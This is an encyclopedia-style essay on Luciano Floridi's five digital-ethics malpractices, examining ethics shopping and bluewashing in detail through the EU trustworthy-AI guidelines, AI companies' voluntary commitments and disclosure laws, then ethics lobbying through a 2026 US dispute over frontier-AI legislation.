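# Luciano Floridi's five ethical risks: ethics shopping, bluewashing, lobbying, dumping and shirking

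## The 2019 article and its first risk, ethics shopping

Ethics shopping, ethics bluewashing, ethics lobbying, ethics dumping and ethics shirking are five malpractices in digital ethics, the study of right and wrong in the design, development and use of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019) grouped them under those names in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, an article about what goes wrong between an organisation's commitment to a set of values and its later actions.

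The article is a nine-page editor's letter in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, published online on 23 May 2019. Floridi presents no data, including on how often the five risks occur, and most of his examples take only a few sentences. He offered the piece as a map for people who want to avoid these risks, so the fair test is whether the definitions pick out real and distinct things and whether the remedies would work.

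Floridi was then professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, where he directed the Digital Ethics Lab, and he chaired the data ethics group of the Alan Turing Institute in London. By his count, organisations had issued more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI alone in the previous two years. Such texts are soft law, meaning declarations, guidelines and principles that are not legally binding. Some, such as Google's AI Principles of June 2018, are also self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry or company writes and enforces for itself.

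Two events that spring formed the article's immediate background. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the company had appointed eight outsiders, including Floridi, to advise it on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition. The council was to meet four times that year, but Google closed it on 4 April, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment". Four days later a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, also including Floridi, published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. He disclosed both memberships in the article's footnotes, where he also listed the debates he had in mind: the Google council, the EU guidelines, and an assessment of Facebook's human rights impact in Myanmar.

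The five risks, in brief:

- Ethics shopping is picking or mixing ethical principles to justify what one already does.
- Ethics bluewashing is making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to appear more digitally ethical than one is.
- Ethics lobbying is using digital ethics to put off, change, replace or escape laws that are good and necessary, or to hold back their enforcement.
- Ethics dumping is exporting research that would be unacceptable at home, and importing its results.
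- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work in a given context the lower one mistakenly thinks its return there to be.

In each entry, Floridi generally describes how the malpractice arises, defines it formally in one sentence, and proposes a strategy against it. He adds that the five are "more clusters than individual risks" and that there may be other clusters. The same conduct can therefore fall under two headings without counting against the scheme, though this also makes the scheme harder to refute. His colleague Josh Cowls suggested grouping shopping, bluewashing and lobbying as "distractive" and dumping and shirking as "destructive". Floridi reports the split without explaining it. Presumably the distractive malpractices draw attention away from conduct that ought to change, while the destructive ones harm people directly, often in places with weak legal protection. Lobbying fits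 its group a little awkwardly, since Floridi thinks that delaying a necessary law can do much damage.

### How ethics shopping works

When dozens of ethical codes are in circulation, nobody is sure which is preferable, and companies and public bodies feel pressure to publish their own for fear of seeming left behind, which adds still more codes. The result is what Floridi calls a "market of principles and values". Anyone in this market can find or assemble principles that fit what they already do and present the match as a justification.

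Ethics shopping is a malpractice because the company fits its principles to its existing conduct instead of changing its conduct to follow them. With 70 codes on offer, every company has to choose somehow, and one that picked a code and then changed its conduct to comply would be using the code properly. Floridi's definition covers adapting and revising principles as well as choosing them, so a company that writes its own code around its existing habits is also ethics shopping.

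Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software cannot show why it ranked a particular person low. Code A requires an explanation for anyone affected by an automated decision. Code B requires "transparency", and under its notes a general public description of how the system works is enough. The company already has such a description on its website, so it adopts Code B and announces that it follows a recognised standard of AI ethics, without changing its software. A rival adopts Code A and spends a year rebuilding its product. Both now advertise a commitment to transparency, and an employer comparing the two products cannot easily see the difference. Floridi stresses this harm, that incompatible standards make comparison harder, and with it competition and accountability.

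Ethics shopping is hard to prove from outside because everything the first company published could be true. Another company might adopt Code B because its managers sincerely believe that individual explanations of rankings mislead people, and on the day of adoption the two companies would look identical. Floridi's definition depends on purpose (the actor chooses "in order to retrofit" existing behaviour), which usually leaves little evidence. The best available evidence is probably whether the company's behaviour changed after it adopted the code.

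Floridi mostly concedes the objection that if the codes all say much the same, there is little to shop for. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent sets of principles and found that all 47 principles fitted under five headings: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability is their term for being able to understand how a system works and to say who is responsible for it. Floridi concluded that much of the variety is in vocabulary.

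He thinks the risk remains because loose wording lets people interpret the same principle in different ways. In the comparison, for example, the Montreal Declaration calls for AI development to promote the autonomy of all human beings, while a House of Lords committee asked only that nobody give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Both are classed as "autonomy". A company whose product steers its users' choices without deceiving them could easily comply with the Lords' version but would have trouble complying with Montreal's. "Justice" likewise covers correcting past discrimination in some documents and sharing prosperity in others.

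Floridi and Cowls also chose their six documents because these were authoritative and came from bodies with varied membership and at least national reach. Agreement among them is weak evidence about the codes that single companies write for themselves, where one would expect ethics shopping to be worst. And if the problem lies in interpretation, an organisation can shop within one vaguely worded code by choosing the reading that suits it.

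### Where the term came from

The term "ethics shopping" predates Floridi's article and had a different meaning before it. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body to the European Commission, used it in its March 2018 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. The group was worried about countries regulating AI at different speeds. It wrote that "regulatory patchworks" could lead to ethics shopping, with AI development and use moving to regions with lower ethical standards. In this sense, ethics shopping means choosing where to work based on local rules, rather than choosing which principles to quote.

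That conduct belongs mostly under dumping in Floridi's scheme. He partly acknowledges the overlap when discussing dumping, where he calls moving research somewhere less demanding "a geographical variation" of ethics shopping. The two senses of ethics shopping need different remedies. A company that relocates is responding to differences in law and enforcement, and a shared list of principles would not stop it. The European Group therefore asked for a common international framework that was legal as well as ethical.

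The shift towards Floridi's meaning had begun by the end of 2018, with Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). Wagner, who directed a computing and privacy lab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, put both "ethics-washing" and "ethics-shopping" in his subtitle. Ethics washing is the more common name for using the appearance of ethics to deflect scrutiny or regulation, and Wagner credited it to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. He took "ethics shopping" from the European Group, but he asked how to tell the many ethical frameworks apart and decide which deserve to be taken seriously, which is close to Floridi's problem.

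Wagner's answer was a set of minimum conditions. A serious ethical commitment, he argued, should:

1. involve everyone with a stake in the matter, early and regularly;
2. provide for independent oversight from outside;
3. make clear how and why decisions were taken;
4. rest on a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for including some values and not others;
5. never substitute ethics for fundamental or human rights;
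6. state how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

The fourth condition addresses shopping most directly. In the example above, the company would have to explain why it preferred Code B's account of transparency to Code A's, and it could not comfortably answer "because we already comply." The conditions apply to any code, so they would help even if the number of codes never fell. Wagner found that neither Google DeepMind's ethics work nor the Commission's plans for its guidelines met many of them. He criticized DeepMind because a member of its ethics team had stressed how ethical the company was while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

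The older meaning was still in use a few weeks before Floridi's article. In slides for the European Parliament dated 19 March 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics shopping by quoting the European Group's sentence about relocation. Floridi cites a different source for the idea of a market of principles, a piece that he and Tim Clement-Jones published in the *New Statesman* on 20 March. His reference list includes neither Wagner nor the European Group. He knew the group's statement, since it is one of the six documents that he and Cowls compared, but it is unclear whether he borrowed the term and changed its meaning or arrived at it separately.

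### The EU guidelines as a remedy

Floridi's strategy against ethics shopping is to establish clear, shared and publicly accepted standards, and he thought the EU now had them. In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a comment of 7 May 2019, he called the EU guidelines the closest thing in the EU to a comprehensive and authoritative standard. Two weeks later he argued that anyone in the EU could now subscribe to the guidelines instead of shopping for an ethics or inventing one. He made the fairly modest claim that this should make the malpractice "at least more obvious if not more difficult".

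The guidelines do much more than list values. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, describes their structure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Under them, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The first chapter sets out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). The second derives seven requirements from these principles, including human oversight, privacy and transparency, and the third turns the requirements into questions for developers to work through. More than 500 people commented on a draft.

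Metzinger, who had also sat on the group, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared, in an article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces long passages of it. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and said the idea of trustworthy AI was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. He also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on their subject. Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, quotes him in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) as praising the document's legal basis in European values but saying that its "genuine normative substance" on concrete applications and long-term risks "has been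 destroyed".

Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, which is closer to Floridi's lobbying than to his shopping. The charge therefore has two parts, that the guidelines held up legislation and that the group emptied them of content. The first would be a serious fault, but only the second would undermine the remedy, because companies could not use empty guidelines as a common standard.

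Most of the evidence on content comes from members of the group, several of whom Klöver and Fanta interviewed for *No red lines*. Metzinger told them that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" is in the final text. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 with their lobbying associations, while Metzinger counted four philosophers in the group.

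The disputes over the text were not always between industry and ethicists. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or become conscious, and replaced it with a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. Smuha also writes that members often did not split by professional background on the most disputed points.

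Smuha replies that the charge of ethics washing was at best directed at the wrong body. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. The guidelines state that they are not intended to replace or deter regulation. They no longer list absolute limits, but they still say that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The final version also explains that "trustworthy" applies to the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself. Smuha points out that the group worked by consensus, so no camp could impose its views, and that every member signed although each had the right to publish a dissent. The signatures, including Metzinger's, do support Smuha's reply to some extent, but the consensus rule is a weaker argument. It stops a bloc from forcing wording in but makes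 it easier for one to keep wording out, which Metzinger says happened.

In his comment of 7 May, Floridi cited Metzinger's article and answered that law and ethics are both necessary. He argued that ethics can help shape new legislation and can go beyond existing legislation, because the law sets the rules of the game but does not show how to play well. He granted that the guidelines were not very original, but thought originality would have been a little worrying after half a century of debate. He disclosed that he had helped write the guidelines he was defending, and that he had received research funding from Google Europe, among other sources.

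Later events mostly favour the defence on the question of delay. In June 2019 the same expert group published policy recommendations that called for exploring binding rules on its "critical concerns", and for considering mandatory audits and advance oversight of high-impact systems. The recommendations listed citizen scoring, surveillance and the duty of AI systems to identify themselves as possible matters for regulation, so part of Metzinger's list returned within three months. Binding law followed with the EU AI Act, whose *Recital 27* cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles. Ethics did not replace legislation in this case, though it may have slowed it somewhat. Klöver and Fanta report that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the ethics guidelines on time. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha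 in the same law journal, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i (2019) argued that the guidelines put off effective enforcement.

Metzinger never rejected the project as a whole. When the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked him whether Europe's insistence on ethical standards had been a mistake, he said no and called the basic European idea exactly right.

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, argue from a close reading of the guidelines that "trustworthy AI" is an empty signifier, a term whose meaning stays open so that groups with conflicting aims can unite behind it. They do not think this makes the guidelines pointless, because the term helped bring lawyers, ethicists and industry into a common regulatory project, but they find that industry's demands dominate that project. The openness is a problem for Floridi's remedy, which uses the guidelines as a yardstick,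 because he blamed loose wording for the persistence of shopping among codes that broadly agree.

Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive impact on their lives, and a job application plausibly qualifies. The applicant-ranking company's general description on its website would not meet that requirement, and a critic could show this by citing one public document. To this extent, Floridi is right that shopping becomes more obvious. But the guidelines also allow a developer to weigh one requirement against another and record the result, and making an algorithm explainable can make it less accurate. The company could subscribe, record that it had put accuracy first, and carry on as before. It could also decline to subscribe and stay with Code B, without legal penalty.

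## Ethics bluewashing and the comparison with greenwashing

Greenwashing means trying to appear more environmentally friendly than one is, and Floridi modelled ethics bluewashing on it as a digital version. His definition covers unsubstantiated or misleading claims about the ethical merits of digital products, services or processes, as well as superficial measures. A company does these things "in order to appear" more ethical than it is.

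The applicant-ranking company, which was ethics shopping when it picked Code B, would be bluewashing if it advertised its rankings as fair without having tested them. A company can also bluewash without shopping, by adopting the strictest code on offer and pretending to meet it.

### Why blue

Floridi chose blue only to signal that the subject is not the environment, since no colour stands for good conduct in digital technology as green does for ecology. He acknowledges in a footnote that the word "bluewashing" already had other uses. The United Nations Global Compact is a voluntary initiative in which companies pledge to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its critics used the word for partnerships that, in their view, mainly improved the companies' reputations. Others applied it to doubtful projects for sustainable water use.

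In those older uses, the blue obviously comes from the UN flag or from water, whereas Floridi's choice of blue is arbitrary. But a technology company that joined the Compact, changed nothing and cited its membership as proof of its digital ethics would be bluewashing in both the UN sense and Floridi's.

### How bluewashing works

A company that bluewashes usually spends a fraction of what it would cost to fix the problem, and the money goes to advertising, sponsorship or an advisory group that may be powerless or not critical enough.

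Suppose the applicant-ranking company sponsors a conference on fair hiring and appoints five academics to an ethics panel that meets twice a year and cannot block a release. Publicity about the panel distracts customers and shareholders from the unexplained rankings, and the company leaves the software unchanged. The panel costs far less than the rival company's year of rebuilding, and it may help win a contract. It therefore serves all four of the goals Floridi lists: to distract, to mask conduct that ought to improve, to save money and to gain an advantage. He thinks bluewashing is tempting because these goals are compatible.

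Floridi does not say whether he had Google's short-lived advisory council in mind. Its members were unpaid, and Google's developers would have been free to ignore their advice.

Ethics shopping makes bluewashing easier. A company can shop for its principles, publicise them widely, and present its products as ethical by that standard. Floridi thinks this combination is easier in digital ethics than in environmental matters, which is probably right, but the difference is one of degree. For example, the consumer goods company SC Johnson put its own "Greenlist" logo on products that met its internal standards, and later settled class actions over the logo.

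### How far the analogy holds

The Greenlist case comes from Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, the article that Floridi cites for the environmental concept. They define greenwashing as a combination of two behaviours, poor environmental performance and positive communication about it, which gives four types of firm:

| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
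|---|---|---|
| Publicises its performance | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| Stays silent | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

The communication half of the greenwashing comparison transfers fairly easily to digital ethics, since anyone can read a company's website. The performance half is harder to transfer. When ten LG refrigerator models carried the American government's Energy Star label, someone could test one with a meter and establish that its stated energy use was wrong and that it missed the efficiency standard.

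The applicant-ranking software's hidden poor performance could mean that it rejects qualified older applicants more often than younger ones, gives nobody a reason for its decisions, or uses data that people never agreed to share. An error rate can be measured, but only with a defensible view of who was qualified and access to the applicants' records, which the company and its customers hold. There is also no agreed way to combine an error rate and an unexplained decision into a single score. Environmental performance has many dimensions too, but most of them can be measured in physical units.

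Some business ethicists argue that bluewashing in AI is more than a digital version of greenwashing. They point out that biased decisions are less visible than an oil spill, and that even experts may not understand how an AI system works. Unlike a refrigerator, an AI product can also change through a software update after someone has tested it. These are good reasons to expect bluewashing to be harder to catch, but they do not make it a different kind of act.

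AI's closest equivalent to emissions data mostly measures disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large AI models on what they make public about them, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. A company could score well by publishing a full account of a harmful product. In the United States, a 1986 law required firms to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and campaigners used the figures to show people the worst polluters in each region. But most other environmental disclosure there was still voluntary in 2011, and Delmas and Burbano thought that greenwashing by a whole firm, as opposed to a product, was very hard to measure. Greenwashing is therefore harder to check against data than Floridi's analogy suggests.

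The two accounts also differ over intent. Delmas and Burbano allow for inadvertent greenwashing, such as when a marketing department overstates a product's merits because it rarely talks to the people who make it. A manager may also announce a green policy, sincerely intending to bear the costs later, but keep putting them off. Floridi's phrase "in order to appear" seems to exclude such cases. The environmental definition is easier for outsiders to apply because they only have to compare claims with conduct.

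Delmas and Burbano regard lax and uncertain regulation as the key driver of greenwashing. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, none from then until 2009, and five in 2009. One of the later cases concerned disposable plates that the retailer Kmart sold as biodegradable. The plates may well have decomposed in compost, but the commission objected that most would end up in landfill or incinerators, where they would not. Terms such as "fair" and "trustworthy" will cause even more trouble than "biodegradable". Floridi mentions uncertain norms and the high cost of doing the right thing in his entry on bluewashing, but leaves weak regulation to his entry on ethics lobbying.

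### Rival names

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab used the term "machinewashing" in the *Boston Globe* in 2019. It covers misleading words, images, omissions and actions about ethical AI. The business ethicists who developed the term in 2022 also included covert lobbying and the prevention of stricter regulation, but Floridi treats these as a separate malpractice.

"AI washing" now mainly means exaggerating or inventing a product's AI capabilities, rather than bluewashing. Elsayed (2026) defines it this way in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, giving the example of rebranding a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered". The paper treats ethics washing as one subtype, as when a company publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. That would clearly be bluewashing in Floridi's sense too.

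"Ethics washing" is still the most common name. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses it for cases where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt writes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, a comment of March 2026, that most people now know the term. It is looser than Floridi's "bluewashing", since it also covers Metzinger's complaint about delayed regulation. Floridi's separate names let a critic accuse a company of exaggerating its ethics without also accusing it of trying to stop a law. The distinction is useful, but "bluewashing" was perhaps not the best name, because the colour is arbitrary and already had another meaning.

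### Transparency and the White House commitments

Floridi recommends countering bluewashing with transparency and education, which he says people already use against greenwashing. In his view, companies should publish evidence for their ethical claims, and the public, executives and members of advisory councils should learn which ethical practices a company actually carries out. He also wants metrics that let users compare the trustworthiness of AI products and, in the longer term, a certification system that would make bluewashing "as visible and shameful as greenwashing".

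The precedent of greenwashing is not altogether encouraging. Delmas and Burbano wrote that greenwashing had skyrocketed, and cited a TerraChoice Group survey that found at least one of seven "sins", which include vagueness as well as lying, in over 95 per cent of products. They thought stricter, enforced regulation would be the most direct remedy, but did not expect it soon. They also wanted mandatory disclosure with outside checks, because firms that must report but are not audited have a reason to exaggerate. Floridi addresses his call for transparency to actors who wish to avoid the appearance of bluewashing. Those determined to bluewash also want to avoid that appearance, and may find it cheaper to buy more publicity than to produce evidence.

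AI companies' voluntary commitments to the US government give some idea of how much evidence companies offer when nobody compels them. Seven companies signed eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing each model's limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

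The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. To score on "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and publish documents showing that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. A company received a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

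The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13.3, though it had only had five months to publish anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered a trust and safety team, and no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology. A similar gap exists for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers found formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent for only four of the 30 leading agents they examined.

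A company could score zero in the White House study without breaking its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Low disclosure alone therefore cannot show that a company meant to mislead.

The high scores should also be read with care. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent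 for the September group. The researchers suggest this may be because the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better. If those practices came before the signature, the companies earned part of their score for promising what they already did, which is close to ethics shopping.

The study's closest examples to bluewashing are companies' claims that they had kept their commitments. Salesforce claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to find flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report them, but it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The claim is therefore unsubstantiated, as Floridi's definition requires, but the published documents do not show whether Salesforce meant to look better than it was.

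Scoring companies' safety commitments can itself encourage bluewashing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which leading developers explain how they will manage severe risks. It acknowledges that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations. Because the paper takes the documents at face value, it may also overrate companies that follow through poorly.

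Companies can also close the gap between words and conduct by promising less instead of behaving better. Delmas and Burbano write that a company can stop greenwashing either by improving its performance or by staying silent about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. A company that openly drops a pledge it would not have kept reduces its bluewashing without making anyone safer.

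### Certificates and ethics offices

Harcourt describes ethics washing as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark", a kitemark being a British mark of product quality. He compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. If a certifier checks nothing, or never refuses anyone, its certificate is one of the superficial measures in Floridi's definition of bluewashing. The LG refrigerators show that even a government-backed label can end up on products that do not deserve it. But that label stood for a definite standard of energy use, so a product's failure to meet it could be detected. A certificate of "trustworthy AI" would likewise need tests that a product can clearly fail.

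An in-house ethics office raises much the same doubt. A theory of power in organisations, which Hickson and colleagues set out in 1971, offers one way to tell a serious office from a symbolic one. It holds that a department has power if it copes with uncertainty that affects other departments, is hard to replace, and is central, meaning that other departments' work depends on it and would soon suffer if it closed. In 2025 philosophers applied the theory to AI ethics offices, suggesting that an investigator could ask whether the office can refuse a project or demand changes and has ever done so, whether other departments follow its rules, and whether its budget and staff are large enough for the amount of development it has to watch. Google's advisory council would have done badly on most of these questions.

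The philosophers define ethics washing purely by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. This definition doesn't require proof of purpose, but it leaves open how much action is sufficient. They also accept that a powerful office is no guarantee. It may be too small for the company, give way whenever a deadline approaches, or help cover up misconduct. Even a powerless office may influence a few researchers for the better. The main practical difficulty is that many of the answers are in charters, budgets and internal decisions, which outsiders seldom see unless the company, a regulator or a whistleblower discloses them.

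### Disclosure by law

American states have begun to require some of the transparency that Floridi hoped companies would offer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about their compliance with the framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This is close to a legal ban on one kind of bluewashing. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a developer's state of mind matters, as it does in Floridi's definition.

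*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

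From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law, and that the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the audit report.

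This is roughly the combination of compulsory disclosure and outside checking that Delmas and Burbano wanted for the environment, but it applies only to a narrow field. Each developer still writes its own framework, so a cautious developer can promise little and pass its audit honestly. None of the three laws covers the company that ranks job applicants, because that company does not develop frontier models.

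## Ethics lobbying, ethics dumping and ethics shirking

### Ethics lobbying

Companies that would rather regulate themselves can also use ethics to keep disclosure laws from passing. By Floridi's definition, this is ethics lobbying only if the laws are "good and necessary".

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would entitle rejected job applicants to an explanation. The applicant-ranking company and most of its competitors publish a joint code promising "meaningful transparency", and ask lawmakers to try the code for two years before legislating. The lawmakers agree. Even if the companies keep every promise in the code, they can still do harm, because rejected applicants go without explanations during those two years.

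Floridi lists other harms besides delay. A code can help companies avoid a demanding interpretation of existing law, so that they comply more easily but against its spirit. When lawmakers do act, they may pass a version that suits the lobbyist, for example one that accepts as an "explanation" the general description that companies already publish. Floridi leaves open whether legislation tends to catch up, which would make such lobbying short-sighted, because a delay can do much damage either way.

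Floridi thinks the digital industry is especially prone to ethics lobbying because its companies can present ethics as an alternative to law in the name of innovation and growth. He considers that argument hard to make in medicine or environmental protection. He probably overstates the contrast with environmental protection, where much disclosure has also been voluntary.

Lobbying also discredits honest self-regulation, even when people merely suspect it. This mattered a great deal to Floridi in 2019, when he still regarded self-regulation as one of the main tools of policy, a view he later gave up. He did not think it could replace the law, but he thought it could complement the law where:

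- no legislation exists yet, as with some experiments in augmented reality;
- legislation exists but needs ethical interpretation, as with the right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law;
- the law permits something that it would be better not to do, such as fully automating a medical procedure without human supervision;
- the law does not require something that it would be better to do, such as improving conditions for gig workers.

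If no bill were before parliament, the companies' code would fill a gap in the law and could be respectable. It becomes lobbying because of how the companies use it, so reading a code is not enough to identify ethics lobbying.

Floridi's main remedy is good legislation and effective enforcement. This is rather circular, since lobbying works by preventing both, and he admits that the remedy is easier to apply when the lobbyist has little influence or the public applies pressure. He also wants people to expose ethics lobbying and distinguish it from genuine self-regulation, preferably under a code of conduct for the whole industry. He reasons that the industry as a whole benefits when the public trusts self-regulation. In the example, however, most of the industry wants the bill postponed. The only company with a clear reason to speak up is the rival that has already rebuilt its product to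 give explanations, and the others could accuse it of wanting a law that hurts only its competitors.

### The 2026 dispute over frontier AI

The words "good and necessary" keep Floridi's definition of ethics lobbying from covering anyone who argues, sincerely and correctly, that a voluntary code would work better than a bad law. But they also mean that nobody can identify ethics lobbying without first judging the law in question, and people on opposite sides of a bill will judge it differently. Arguments over American AI law in late 2026 illustrate the problem.

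On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the findings of both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised not to support "guardrails" on AI, and the Speaker of the House spoke of "steady hands" but offered no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

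The accord resembles ethics lobbying because it offered voluntary promises in place of a law, but there is no public evidence that the companies used it to stop a particular bill. The accord also stated that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Trump had just ruled out guardrails, so the companies had little need to persuade him.

Two months later one of the signatories asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible law for frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and pace the development of the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new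 model could help develop the next, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Amodei described Anthropic's own voluntary measures as first steps towards this framework. This appears to be the opposite of ethics lobbying, because he offered voluntary ethics as a reason to legislate.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of that September, that Anthropic advocated regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture.

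The two men may disagree less about principle than the phrase suggests. In October, when a draft bill by Anthropic was circulating in Congress, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He objected to the threshold, which counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A revenue threshold, like the one in the Illinois law, would meet much of that objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

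Some of those advocates thought Anthropic's draft was too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could forestall stronger regulation. Evaluators could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but did not require it to consider the harm of releasing it. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

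Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied and replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would settle for.

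Who, then, was ethics lobbying?

If Amodei's proposed law is good and necessary, Sacks was helping to delay it. But according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks mostly argued from the cost to small companies, and he preferred product liability to an approval regime. That is ordinary political opposition rather than ethics lobbying, because he did not offer voluntary ethics as a substitute for law. If Sacks is right that the law would do more harm than good, Amodei was not ethics lobbying either, because he was not delaying a good law. He would be guilty of regulatory capture, which Floridi's definition of ethics lobbying covers only when it displaces something better.

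Hashim's complaint fits the definition best because, if the state laws are good and necessary, a company with a reputation for safety was proposing to replace them with something weaker. But one would still have to show that Anthropic was exploiting its ethical reputation, rather than asking for a bill it sincerely thought adequate.

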